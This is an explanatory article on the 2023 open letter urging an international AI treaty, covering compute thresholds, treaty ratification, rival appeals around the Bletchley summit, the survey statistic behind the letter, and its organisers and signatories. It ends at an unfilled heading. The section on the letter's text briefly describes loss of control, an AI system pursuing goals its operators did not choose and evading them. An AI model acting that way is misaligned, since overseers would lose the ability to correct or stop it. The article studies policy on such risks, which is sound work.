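# The 2023 Open Letter Calling for an International AI Treaty

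## What was the letter, and why did it appear when it did?

At the end of October 2023, a small group led by Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, published a short public appeal titled "Urging an International AI Treaty: An Open Letter". The signatories asked governments worldwide to develop and ratify a treaty to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and secure its benefits for everyone. They wanted the treaty to limit the computing power behind any one model, create a joint safety laboratory, provide access to models whose abilities stay within safe limits, and set up a commission to monitor compliance. The group's press release, PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), is dated 30 October, two days before the British government opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley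 Park.

### Compute and capability

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. Training takes most of it up front. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Developers feed the model text in small fragments called tokens and have it guess each next token. Software measures the error in each guess and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After hundreds of billions of tokens, these adjustments produce a working model.

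Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second.) A common rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations are used to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a 3 with 23 zeros after it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, later urged governments to treat any advanced model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk, a threshold about thirty times the GPT-3 figure.

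People propose regulating the computing power used to train AI because using more of it has tended to produce more capable models. A larger model can capture subtler patterns, more text gives it more patterns to capture, and both require more compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI researchers found that a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so that ten times the compute cut the error by about 11 per cent. Error at predicting text is only a proxy for what a model can do, and abilities that people care about appeared with even these small-looking reductions. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues noted in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, while the systems of four years later wrote software and advised on intellectual topics. Developers had not programmed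 those abilities in, and often had not foreseen them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also wrote that technology companies had the cash reserves to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 soon.

AI also improves because developers find better designs and get more out of the same amount of compute. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement from the week after the summit, credited the speed of AI progress to both compute and these improvements. Still, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while nobody can reliably estimate a model's abilities that early.

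### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It usually takes effect in four steps. First, negotiators agree on a text. Governments then sign it, which commits them not to undermine its purpose in the meantime but does not yet oblige them to carry it out. Next, each state ratifies the treaty, meaning that it formally consents to be bound, generally after approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. Finally, the treaty enters into force once a condition in its text is met, often a set number of ratifications.

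Any of these steps can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks in 1982 on START, a treaty that cut their long-range nuclear arsenals. They signed it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but was still not in force in October 2023, because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it had not done so.

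A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because no world legislature can overrule those that refuse. If most governments agreed to limit training compute but a country with large data centres stayed out, developers there could lawfully exceed the limit. So which countries would take part, especially China, mattered more to people who wanted a treaty than to those who wanted a conference.

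### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The first of the year's public appeals was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, released about a week earlier, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. It also asked for official tracking of large pools of computing power. The institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced a pause. One weakness of the request was that it gave no measure for "more powerful than GPT-4", so a laboratory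 wishing to comply would have had to decide for itself what the phrase meant.

The next appeal was a single sentence. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The sentence contained no policy, which probably helped attract signatures, since those three executives seem unlikely to have agreed on a compute limit at the time.

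Eight days later, Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced an AI summit for the autumn. The government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* referred to the experts' warning of the week before. The stated aim was for key countries, technology companies and researchers to agree safety measures for evaluating and monitoring the most serious risks. Sunak, who was in Washington that day, spoke of "likeminded allies" developing an international framework.

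China did not fit that description, but the government invited it anyway. In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the decision by arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading nation in the technology, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. HuffPost UK reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, called China a threat and said that engaging with it made Britain look weak. On 26 October, LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) carried confirmation that Beijing had accepted. The same day, the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can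 expect China to play by AI rules* printed the core of her argument, which was that the Chinese state sees AI as an instrument of control and that its record on international law gives no reason to expect it to keep an agreement.

Cleverly's and Truss's points both bear on a treaty, and both can be true. Cleverly's is about membership, since an absent China would be under no obligation. Truss's is about trust, and if it is right, other states could rely on a Chinese signature only as far as they could check China's compliance. The suspicion was mutual. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published on 30 October, still treated Chinese attendance as uncertain. The United States had just tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, and a day later Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that favoured cooperation and opposed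 "barriers", a fairly plain reference to the American controls.

### What the summit was for

Sunak had set a modest agenda four days earlier. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) promised to push for the first international statement on the nature of the risks, arguing that countries cannot work together against a danger without a shared understanding of it. He would also propose a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science. He was openly reluctant to introduce binding rules. Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because he generally favoured innovation and partly because he thought legislators did not yet understand AI well enough to write sensible laws for it. In the meantime, a new AI Safety Institute would test models for the government.

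The second reason is respectable, but treaties take years. A government that waits for full understanding before it starts negotiating may still have no treaty long after it gains that understanding.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) described four kinds of participant at the summit: governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and research experts. PRWeb put the total at only 100 people, including foreign representatives. US Vice-President Kamala Harris was due to attend, but several leaders of the G7 group of large economies were not.

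### The other appeals of late October

The meeting drew petitions because it was small and its agenda was open. Bilge's group was one of several that published one in the last eight days of the month, and the others asked for rather different things.

On 24 October, Bengio, Hinton and 22 others released "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a consensus paper by researchers that TIME at first described as an open letter and then corrected. "Managing AI Risks" called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It recommended that regulators monitor how companies use supercomputers, examine advanced systems before release, and require developers to register models and report incidents. For exceptionally capable future models, it said governments should be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities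 appeared. Until such rules existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if a model reached a given dangerous ability. Most of this was work for national authorities. The paper also called for international safety standards and said national institutions should be able to facilitate international agreements, but it did not outline one.

The licensing proposal met a common objection to this kind of regulation, that it entrenches large firms because small ones cannot afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", because only developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence. This answers the objection for small firms that use or build modest systems, but less fully for new companies that want to compete with the leading developers. Those companies would need a great deal of money for compute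 anyway.

The next day the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, published a joint letter seeking three policies from the United States alone.

A statement then came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists held earlier in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio and Russell had convened the meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that helped to run the meeting, the participants recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of the developers. They also proposed "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Internationally,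 they asked for a "coordination process", which could mean almost anything from an annual meeting to a treaty. The statement showed, during the row over China's invitation, that senior scientists from both countries could agree on a text, although they could not bind their governments to it.

In the last of these appeals, on 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Sunak to protest against the summit itself. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), which announced the letter, called the summit a closed-door event in which the companies that build the most advanced systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. The full text, which the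 TUC published, described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited". It contrasted the summit's concern with remote existential risks with harms already under way, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and biometric surveillance. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to those harms to have an equal seat at the summit and in whatever followed.

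The two letters were compatible enough for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to sign both, although that complaint seems at odds with the focus on catastrophe in Bilge's letter. Marcus, who had signed the treaty letter first, called this one perhaps historic. Many people put their names to several of these documents. Bengio's name is on the pause letter, the extinction statement, the October paper, the Ditchley statement and the call for a treaty, all within about seven months.

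Although many of the names overlapped, only Bilge's group asked for a treaty by name and listed the institutions and limits it should contain. Everyone else that fortnight had proposed binding rules in national law or left the international form open. The organisers also asked the summit to set up a working group, with broad international support, to draft a blueprint, though this request appeared in the press release and not in the list of components. Geoffrey Odlum, a retired American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, said in the same release that such a treaty was feasible and lacked only the political will of the leading powers. Sunak's plan for the two days at Bletchley included a statement and a panel of scientists, but no negotiation.

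## What does the letter say, and does its argument hold?

Bilge's group argued in a very short letter that governments should begin the treaty negotiation that Sunak had left off his agenda. The signatories had reasonable evidence that the danger was serious, although they overstated their main statistic. They offered almost no evidence that a treaty of this design would reduce that danger.

### The text

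The signatories begin by calling on governments to respond to three kinds of potentially catastrophic risk. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using a capable system to help design a pathogen. Systemic risks come from many people and firms relying on AI at once, which can cause harm nobody intended. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose, and they cannot stop it.

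The signatories then appeal to expert opinion. They write that half of AI researchers see more than a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI, and link to a 2022 survey. They also cite May's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which does not commit its signatories to a treaty.

The central aim of the treaty, according to the letter, should be to prevent "the unchecked escalation of the capabilities of AI systems" while keeping their benefits. The word "unchecked" leaves room for progress that somebody has examined and allowed, so this is a milder demand than a halt. The signatories suggest four core components:

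- Global compute thresholds. States would uphold thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as better algorithms get more out of the same compute.
- A CERN for AI Safety. A joint laboratory, named after the European centre for particle physics, would pool money and expertise for safety research and give countries a place to develop safe AI together.
- Safe APIs. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another remotely. People would get this kind of access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, which should weaken the incentive to race.
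- A compliance commission. An international body would monitor whether the parties keep the treaty.

The signatories cite the institutions that states built around nuclear technology as a precedent. They also call AI a common good and close by asking for a working group to draft a blueprint.

The phrase "common good" is doubtful as a description of AI in 2023, because a few companies owned the leading models and could cut off anyone's access. It makes more sense as a claim about who ought to benefit. That claim depends heavily on the safe APIs, since a limit on training does not by itself help a country that has no advanced model.

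### The argument in steps

Petitions rarely spell out all their reasoning. With the unstated steps filled in, this one runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, systemic effects or loss of control.
2. The danger grows as AI systems become more capable.
3. Compute thresholds and shared safety research would keep capabilities within safe bounds.
4. Companies and countries that compete with one another will not hold back alone.
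5. States can agree on such rules and check that others follow them, as they have with nuclear technology.
6. Governments should therefore develop and ratify a treaty with the four components.

The expert opinion in the letter supports only the claim that a catastrophe is possible. The link between capability and danger is plausible for misuse and loss of control, since a system too weak to help design a pathogen or evade its operators poses little threat of either kind. The link is less plausible for systemic risks. A model far below any likely threshold could still spread false information or displace workers if hundreds of millions of people used it, and a limit on the next model would not change that. Safe APIs might add to the problem by widening access.

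### What AI researchers told the surveys

The statistic comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent.

Participants had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent. Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave that outcome at least 10 per cent, while 25 per cent gave it zero.

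"Half" is a fair rounding of 48 per cent, but "more than 10 per cent" is wrong because the survey result is for "at least 10 per cent". The difference could be large, since people tend to choose round numbers when naming a probability and many probably answered exactly 10. The letter also omits the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which matters to anyone who doubts that it will. "AI researchers" is a generous description of about 270 people, 48 per cent of the 559 who answered this question. A campaigner on the other side could have written, more accurately, that half of the 559 put the chance at 5 per cent or less.

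The survey contains a better source for the claim. AI Impacts also asked small random groups more direct questions. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and its median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Its median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half of that group answered 10 or more. The higher second figure is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either noise or the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

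A larger survey was already under way when the letter appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, a response rate of 15 per cent. The results came out the following January, too late for Bilge's group to use.

| What respondents estimated | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
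|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Median 5%; 48% said at least 10% (559 people) | Median 5%; 38% said at least 10% (2,704 people) |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% (149 people) | Median 5% (1,321 people) |
| Inability to control AI causes it | Median 10% (162 people) | Median 10% (661 people) |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5% (655 people) |

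The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent on the question behind the letter's statistic. On the three direct questions in 2023, the share was between 41 and 51 per cent, with a majority only on the question worded in terms of control. The fall is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried, because the average answers to the direct questions hardly changed between the two years. A later treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the newer figure correctly, including both "at least" and the assumption about machine intelligence.

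Some critics reject the survey altogether. After newspapers reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction, Scientific American published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One worry is that people who already feared AI were keener to reply. AI Impacts, defending its methods in an *FAQ*, answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that alarmed researchers did not produce the median, but it does not cover the share answering 10 per cent or more, which is the number in the letter.

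The survey doesn't show that its respondents are right. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting and that wording can change the answers a great deal. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so their estimates, high or low, may not reflect much study of the question.

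Still, a 5 per cent chance of extinction would justify a great deal of diplomacy if that estimate were anywhere near right, so the case for taking the danger seriously does not depend on the 10 per cent figure.

### From a grave risk to a treaty

The surveys give much less support to the remedy. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A treaty that countries obeyed would come close to meeting that condition, since nobody would lose ground to a rival. About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress.

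Most of the researchers saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but on the whole they did not want to slow down. These views are compatible, because someone can fear AI and also think that delay would lead to deaths, or that extra time is useless unless people use it for safety work. The respondents largely agreed on safety work, with 70 per cent wanting society to give it a higher priority, compared with 69 per cent in the 2022 survey. The letter's own source is therefore better evidence for the joint laboratory than for the compute thresholds.

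Researchers' opinions may have changed since. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and the full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys' questions differ too much to measure any change in opinion. Even a majority for slowing down would not show that a treaty is the right way to do it.

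To justify a treaty, the signatories needed to show that compute thresholds would limit the capabilities that matter, that the leading countries would join and comply, and that national laws would do worse. The letter asserts or assumes all three. Compute is a sensible proxy for capability but an imperfect one, as the letter acknowledges by including a procedure for lowering the thresholds. The nuclear precedent it cites shows that rival states have sometimes agreed to restrain a dangerous technology, which is some reason to try. But if only the more careful countries complied, a treaty could increase the danger by giving the less careful ones the lead.

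The best reason to prefer a treaty to national law is competition. A government that licenses its own developers strictly must worry that foreign rivals will overtake them. The letter touches on this only when it mentions a "dangerous race" in its item on safe APIs. Two of the people behind it were clearer in statements that PRWeb carried. Bart Selman, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, warned of strong commercial incentives to build and release more capable systems as quickly as possible. Bilge called AI safety as much a geopolitical problem as a technical one.

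In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies confirmed that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. If they are right, states could hardly have put the four components into effect in 2023. But their request resembles the letter's closing request for a working group, which is a reasonable way to find out which tools a treaty would need. The letter therefore makes a stronger case for starting to draft a treaty than for ratifying one with these contents.

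### How the press release differs

The group's press release describes a somewhat different proposal. It lists three components and still aims for benefits for all, but it omits the safe APIs, which were meant to deliver much of that benefit. Under the letter's proposal, a country that accepted limits could expect to use safe models in return, and so would have less reason to build its own. The release also describes the joint laboratory only as a way to pool resources for safety and doesn't mention developing AI there.

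The thresholds also change in the release. A compute threshold can be a cap, above which nobody may train a model, or a trigger, above which duties such as a safety review begin. The letter's wording allows either. The organisers' summary in the release calls the thresholds "limits" on the computation that developers can use, which is a cap. But in the same release Bengio, the best-known signatory, asks that companies building systems beyond some level of computing power be "demonstrably safe". That sounds like a trigger, since a company that could prove its system safe would presumably be free to go ahead. He and the organisers were apparently describing different rules.

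The release also does not mention lowering the thresholds over time. If they stayed fixed, a limit that looked strict in 2023 would allow steadily more capable models as algorithms improved.

The group added some material in its press release, which compares the compliance commission to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear sites. The release also cites a poll in nine countries, commissioned by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in which most people in every country shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI and about its use in cyberattacks and bioweapons. Like the survey of researchers, the poll is evidence of worry about the danger but not of support for a treaty.

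The last difference is that the release ties the working group to Bletchley, while the letter does not tie it to any particular meeting. With the release's deadline, anyone could check by the evening of 2 November whether the campaign's request had been met. But governments had only two days to agree on a new negotiating body, so a failure to create one there would reveal little about their views on a treaty.

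## Who organised the letter, and who signed it?

Five people organised the letter, with very little money and without the backing of an institution. Their main asset was the list of signatories, which included one of the world's most cited scientists, a board member of a leading AI company and a senior researcher from China's state academy of sciences. The signatories gave the student-led campaign some standing, but they wanted noticeably different things from a treaty.

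### The organisers

In October 2023 Tolga Bilge was studying for a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Bergen in Norway. He was also a "superforecaster", a title that the company Good Judgment gives to people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. PRWeb listed four other members of the team:

- Eli Lifland, co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety
- Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect
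- Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute
- Siméon Campos, co-founder of SaferAI, an organisation that worked on AI risk management and European technical standards

They called themselves the "AI Treaty initiative group", and journalists with questions had to contact Bilge himself.

Everyone except Campos belonged to Samotsvety. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the group won a public forecasting tournament in both 2020 and 2021, the second time by a wide margin. Bilge's Brier score on Good Judgment's public site was 0.164, against 0.254 for the median forecaster. The Brier score measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. These records are impressive, but tournament questions usually resolve within months or a few years. Skill at them may not carry over to judging whether a treaty would prevent an unprecedented catastrophe,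 still less to drafting a treaty. The press release describes none of the five as a lawyer or a diplomat.

### Origins and funding

The letter began as part of a forecasting project that Bilge described in a 2023 funding application, *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*. The application was posted on Manifund, a website where donors choose small charitable projects to support. Samotsvety had already made conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if a policy goes ahead, for two policies. Comparing such a forecast with the estimate for a world without the policy gives a rough measure of how much the policy would help. One policy was the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in March. The other was an early version of the draft treaty which, unlike the letter, included dismantling large clusters of AI chips.

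Bilge's budget was $9,000, with $3,000 for a web developer and a year's hosting, $4,000 to pay forecasters for past and future work, and $2,000 for work on the treaty. Until then everyone had worked unpaid, and Bilge earned about $1,000 a month from other forecasting groups. Marcus Abramovitch, a donor, covered the whole amount, according to his page on Manifund. He thought the project was cheap for what it might achieve, though he wondered how much forecasting in this area differed from attaching numbers to guesses. No other funding for the letter is publicly known.

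Austin Chen of Manifund approved the application but doubted that the letter was worth doing. Chen expected its impact to be "~nil" unless the organisers worked with others in AI governance. Bilge agreed and said the group would not go ahead without significant support from people in AI safety and governance. The signatories he later recruited provided that support.

Bilge had also worried that pushing for an early treaty could produce a weak one that made a strong one harder to get, and that badly motivated people could capture the institutions a strong treaty created. The first worry applies to the letter itself, because its wording on compute thresholds is loose enough to cover a weak treaty.

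The application named Campos, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez as people who would help spread the results. Wasil was also working with ControlAI, which campaigned for strict limits on AI development. That October, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a global cap on compute and a multinational consortium for advanced AI. Andrea Miotti also worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, signed the letter. The campaign drew on a fairly small circle of people who already knew one another's proposals.

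### The signatories

There is no reliable total for the number of signatures. The Daily Mail reported "hundreds". The organisers put forward twelve names as especially notable.

| Signatory | Position in October 2023 | Known role at the summit or the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist and Turing Award winner | His institute, Mila, was on the summit's list |
| Yi Zeng | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Chaired a summit session; member of the UN advisory body on AI |
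| Bart Selman | Former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | None listed |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist | None listed |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | Summit attendee |
| Eleanor "Nell" Watson | President of the European Responsible AI Office | None listed |
| Victoria Krakovna | Senior scientist at Google DeepMind; helped to found the Future of Life Institute | None listed |
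| Ramana Kumar | Former senior research scientist at DeepMind | None listed |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Board member of Anthropic | None listed |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute | Member of the UN advisory body on AI |
| Connor Leahy | Chief executive of Conjecture | Summit attendee |
| Geoffrey Odlum | Former director at the US National Security Council | None listed |

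The signatories were a less varied group than their job titles suggest, though the press release called them "a historic coalition". Tegmark, Krakovna and Tallinn had all helped to found the institute behind the pause letter. Several of the researchers had signed earlier appeals, including Selman, who is listed as a signatory of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement from May. Governments had already heard from many of them that year.

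All twelve are individuals, and the organisers claimed no support from any company or government. Krakovna's and Muehlhauser's signatures are the most surprising, because a limit on compute could restrict the companies they served. They may have reasoned that a treaty would bind rivals equally, but this is a guess, as neither gave a statement for the release. None of the three company heads who had signed May's extinction statement is among the twelve. They presumably did not sign, since the organisers would hardly have left out such prominent names. Bilge's group had apparently lost their support by asking for an actual policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are not among the twelve either.

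Tallinn and Leahy had both built organisations in the field. Tallinn was also a major donor to AI safety work and an early investor in Anthropic, so he had a stake both in limiting AI and in a company that limits could restrict. Odlum was the only one of the twelve the organisers presented as a former government official. His work on nuclear non-proliferation gave the campaign some of the diplomatic experience that its organisers lacked.

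The release also said that several signatories either sat on the UN's new advisory body on AI or had invitations to the Bletchley summit. The UN secretary-general had announced the advisory body four days earlier. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists only two of the twelve, Tallinn and Yi Zeng. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, all 39 members served in a personal capacity, so neither man's signature committed the UN to anything. For the summit, the UK government published only the names of organisations. Its list includes Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Mila, but does not show whether a particular employee or director attended.

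The signatories also included less prominent people, such as the blogger who wrote *Why I Signed the AI Treaty Open Letter*. The blogger believed advanced AI could bring abundance or devastate everything people cherish, and wanted "common sense safeguards" in place before it arrived.

### What the signatories wanted

Six of the twelve supplied statements for the press release. Bengio asked for proof of safety above some level of computing power, which would in effect trigger the requirement. He also wanted governments to agree that research into the risks was urgent, partly so that they could protect the public.

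Marcus was drawn to the proposed joint laboratory, having asked for a CERN for AI since 2017. "No letter is perfect," he wrote, but he loved that this one called for concrete action. He doubted that anyone would ever build trustworthy AI without deep international collaboration. That is a reason to develop better systems together, whether or not anyone limits compute.

Yi Zeng warned that models could evolve in unexpected ways unless people designed them very carefully. He asked for global consensus and joint action, "starting from AI major powers". He wanted leading researchers and companies to share what they knew about building AI safely, "leaving no one behind". None of the six mentioned the safe APIs, although Yi Zeng's last phrase comes close to the APIs' purpose.

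The other three statements were mostly about the need for an agreement. Watson asked for strong new international institutions and common-sense rules, and Selman asked for an agreement to control and manage the risks, but neither said what these should contain. Odlum cited existing weapons treaties as precedents and was the only one to mention rules that states could verify and enforce.

Signatories also disagreed about the technology. Selman claimed that ChatGPT already had reasoning and decision-making abilities beyond those of most people, while Marcus had spent years arguing that systems of this kind do not reason reliably. Both could still want a treaty, Selman because AI was already so capable and Marcus because it was so untrustworthy.

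People commonly sign an open letter for different reasons, which is a problem only if someone counts the signatures as votes for a particular rule, especially a hard cap on training. Of the six statements, only Bengio's mentioned computing power, and he did not ask for a cap. The signatures are good evidence that a range of experts wanted governments to negotiate, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted the treaty to require.

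### Yi Zeng and the Chinese government

Yi Zeng was the signatory most likely to interest people outside the field, because China's invitation to the summit was in dispute. The organisers described him as "the leading expert on AI safety and governance in China" and noted that he had recently briefed the UN Security Council. His employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a state institution, so readers could easily take his signature as a signal from Beijing.

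The Chinese government's representative was Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, rather than Yi Zeng. The British list of attendees put the Academy under academia and China separately under governments. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, also counted the Academy among the non-governmental attendees.

Wu's position partly overlapped with the letter's. At the opening session he said that China was willing to contribute to an international AI governance mechanism with broad participation. He also cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched two weeks before. Concordia AI explained that in this document China supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, wanted risk-based testing, and called for AI to remain under human control. It was unclear what kind of institution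 China had in mind.

Compute limits are harder to reconcile with Wu's statement at the summit, reported by Reuters, that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size. A single threshold for all countries might formally respect that principle, but if American companies had already trained models above it, Beijing could reasonably object that the treaty would lock in their lead.

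Yi Zeng's signature shows that a prominent scientist at a Chinese state institution felt able to endorse a treaty publicly. It may also mean that officials did not find the idea unacceptable, since Chinese academics in his position have reason to be careful about what they sign. It does not support any stronger conclusion. Other leading Chinese scientists shared his concern about AI risk. International Dialogues on AI Safety, the current name of the series of meetings that began at Ditchley Park, lists him, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang HongJiang among the signatories of that October's statement, which backed registration and audits for advanced models. Yi Zeng is the only person from a Chinese institution among the treaty letter's twelve.

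At Bletchley he chaired the discussion of unpredictable advances in AI. The summary of that session in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) calls for rigorous testing of new models in secure conditions and warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release. It mentions neither a treaty nor a limit on compute, even though the chair had signed the letter. This is no sign that he had changed his mind, because a chair reports what the participants discussed.

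### Press coverage

The letter seems to have received little coverage. The Daily Mail reported it, and sites that republish corporate announcements carried the press release. *Urging an International AI Treaty* also appeared in shortened form on LessWrong, an online forum whose readers already worried about AI risk. Concordia AI's newsletter discussed the Ditchley statement and "Managing AI Risks" at length but did not mention the letter, even though Yi Zeng had signed it.

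Timing was part of the trouble, since by 30 October an editor had seen several such appeals and had a summit to prepare for. Six days before the letter came out, The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) had already noted that open letters about AI risk "are amassing". That article was about "Managing AI Risks", which TIME also covered. The release also shows signs of haste, such as a typo in the statement from Odlum, the retired diplomat, who supports negotiating "an international AI safety treat".

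### What the organisers did next

Bilge went on to make a career of campaigning for limits on AI. On his social media profile, he describes himself as an AI policy researcher at ControlAI and still lists the websites of both the letter and the draft treaty. In 2024 he and Miotti, with others, co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. By September 2025 he was promoting a ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligence, a much blunter demand than the letter's adjustable thresholds.

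After the letter, the group existed mostly in name. Bilge signed as "Leader of aitreaty.org" on a later appeal from Encode, the youth campaign formerly called Encode Justice. Rufo Guerreschi has since counted AITreaty.org among the ten member organisations of a coalition named after the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

Lifland joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, where he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and in 2026 returned to the subject of compute with a proposal on disclosing it. Tallinn helped fund the group. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists him as the source of a 2025 grant of about $2 million, including a matching pledge. Hickman became a technical product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Molly Hickman*.

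## How would a global compute threshold work?

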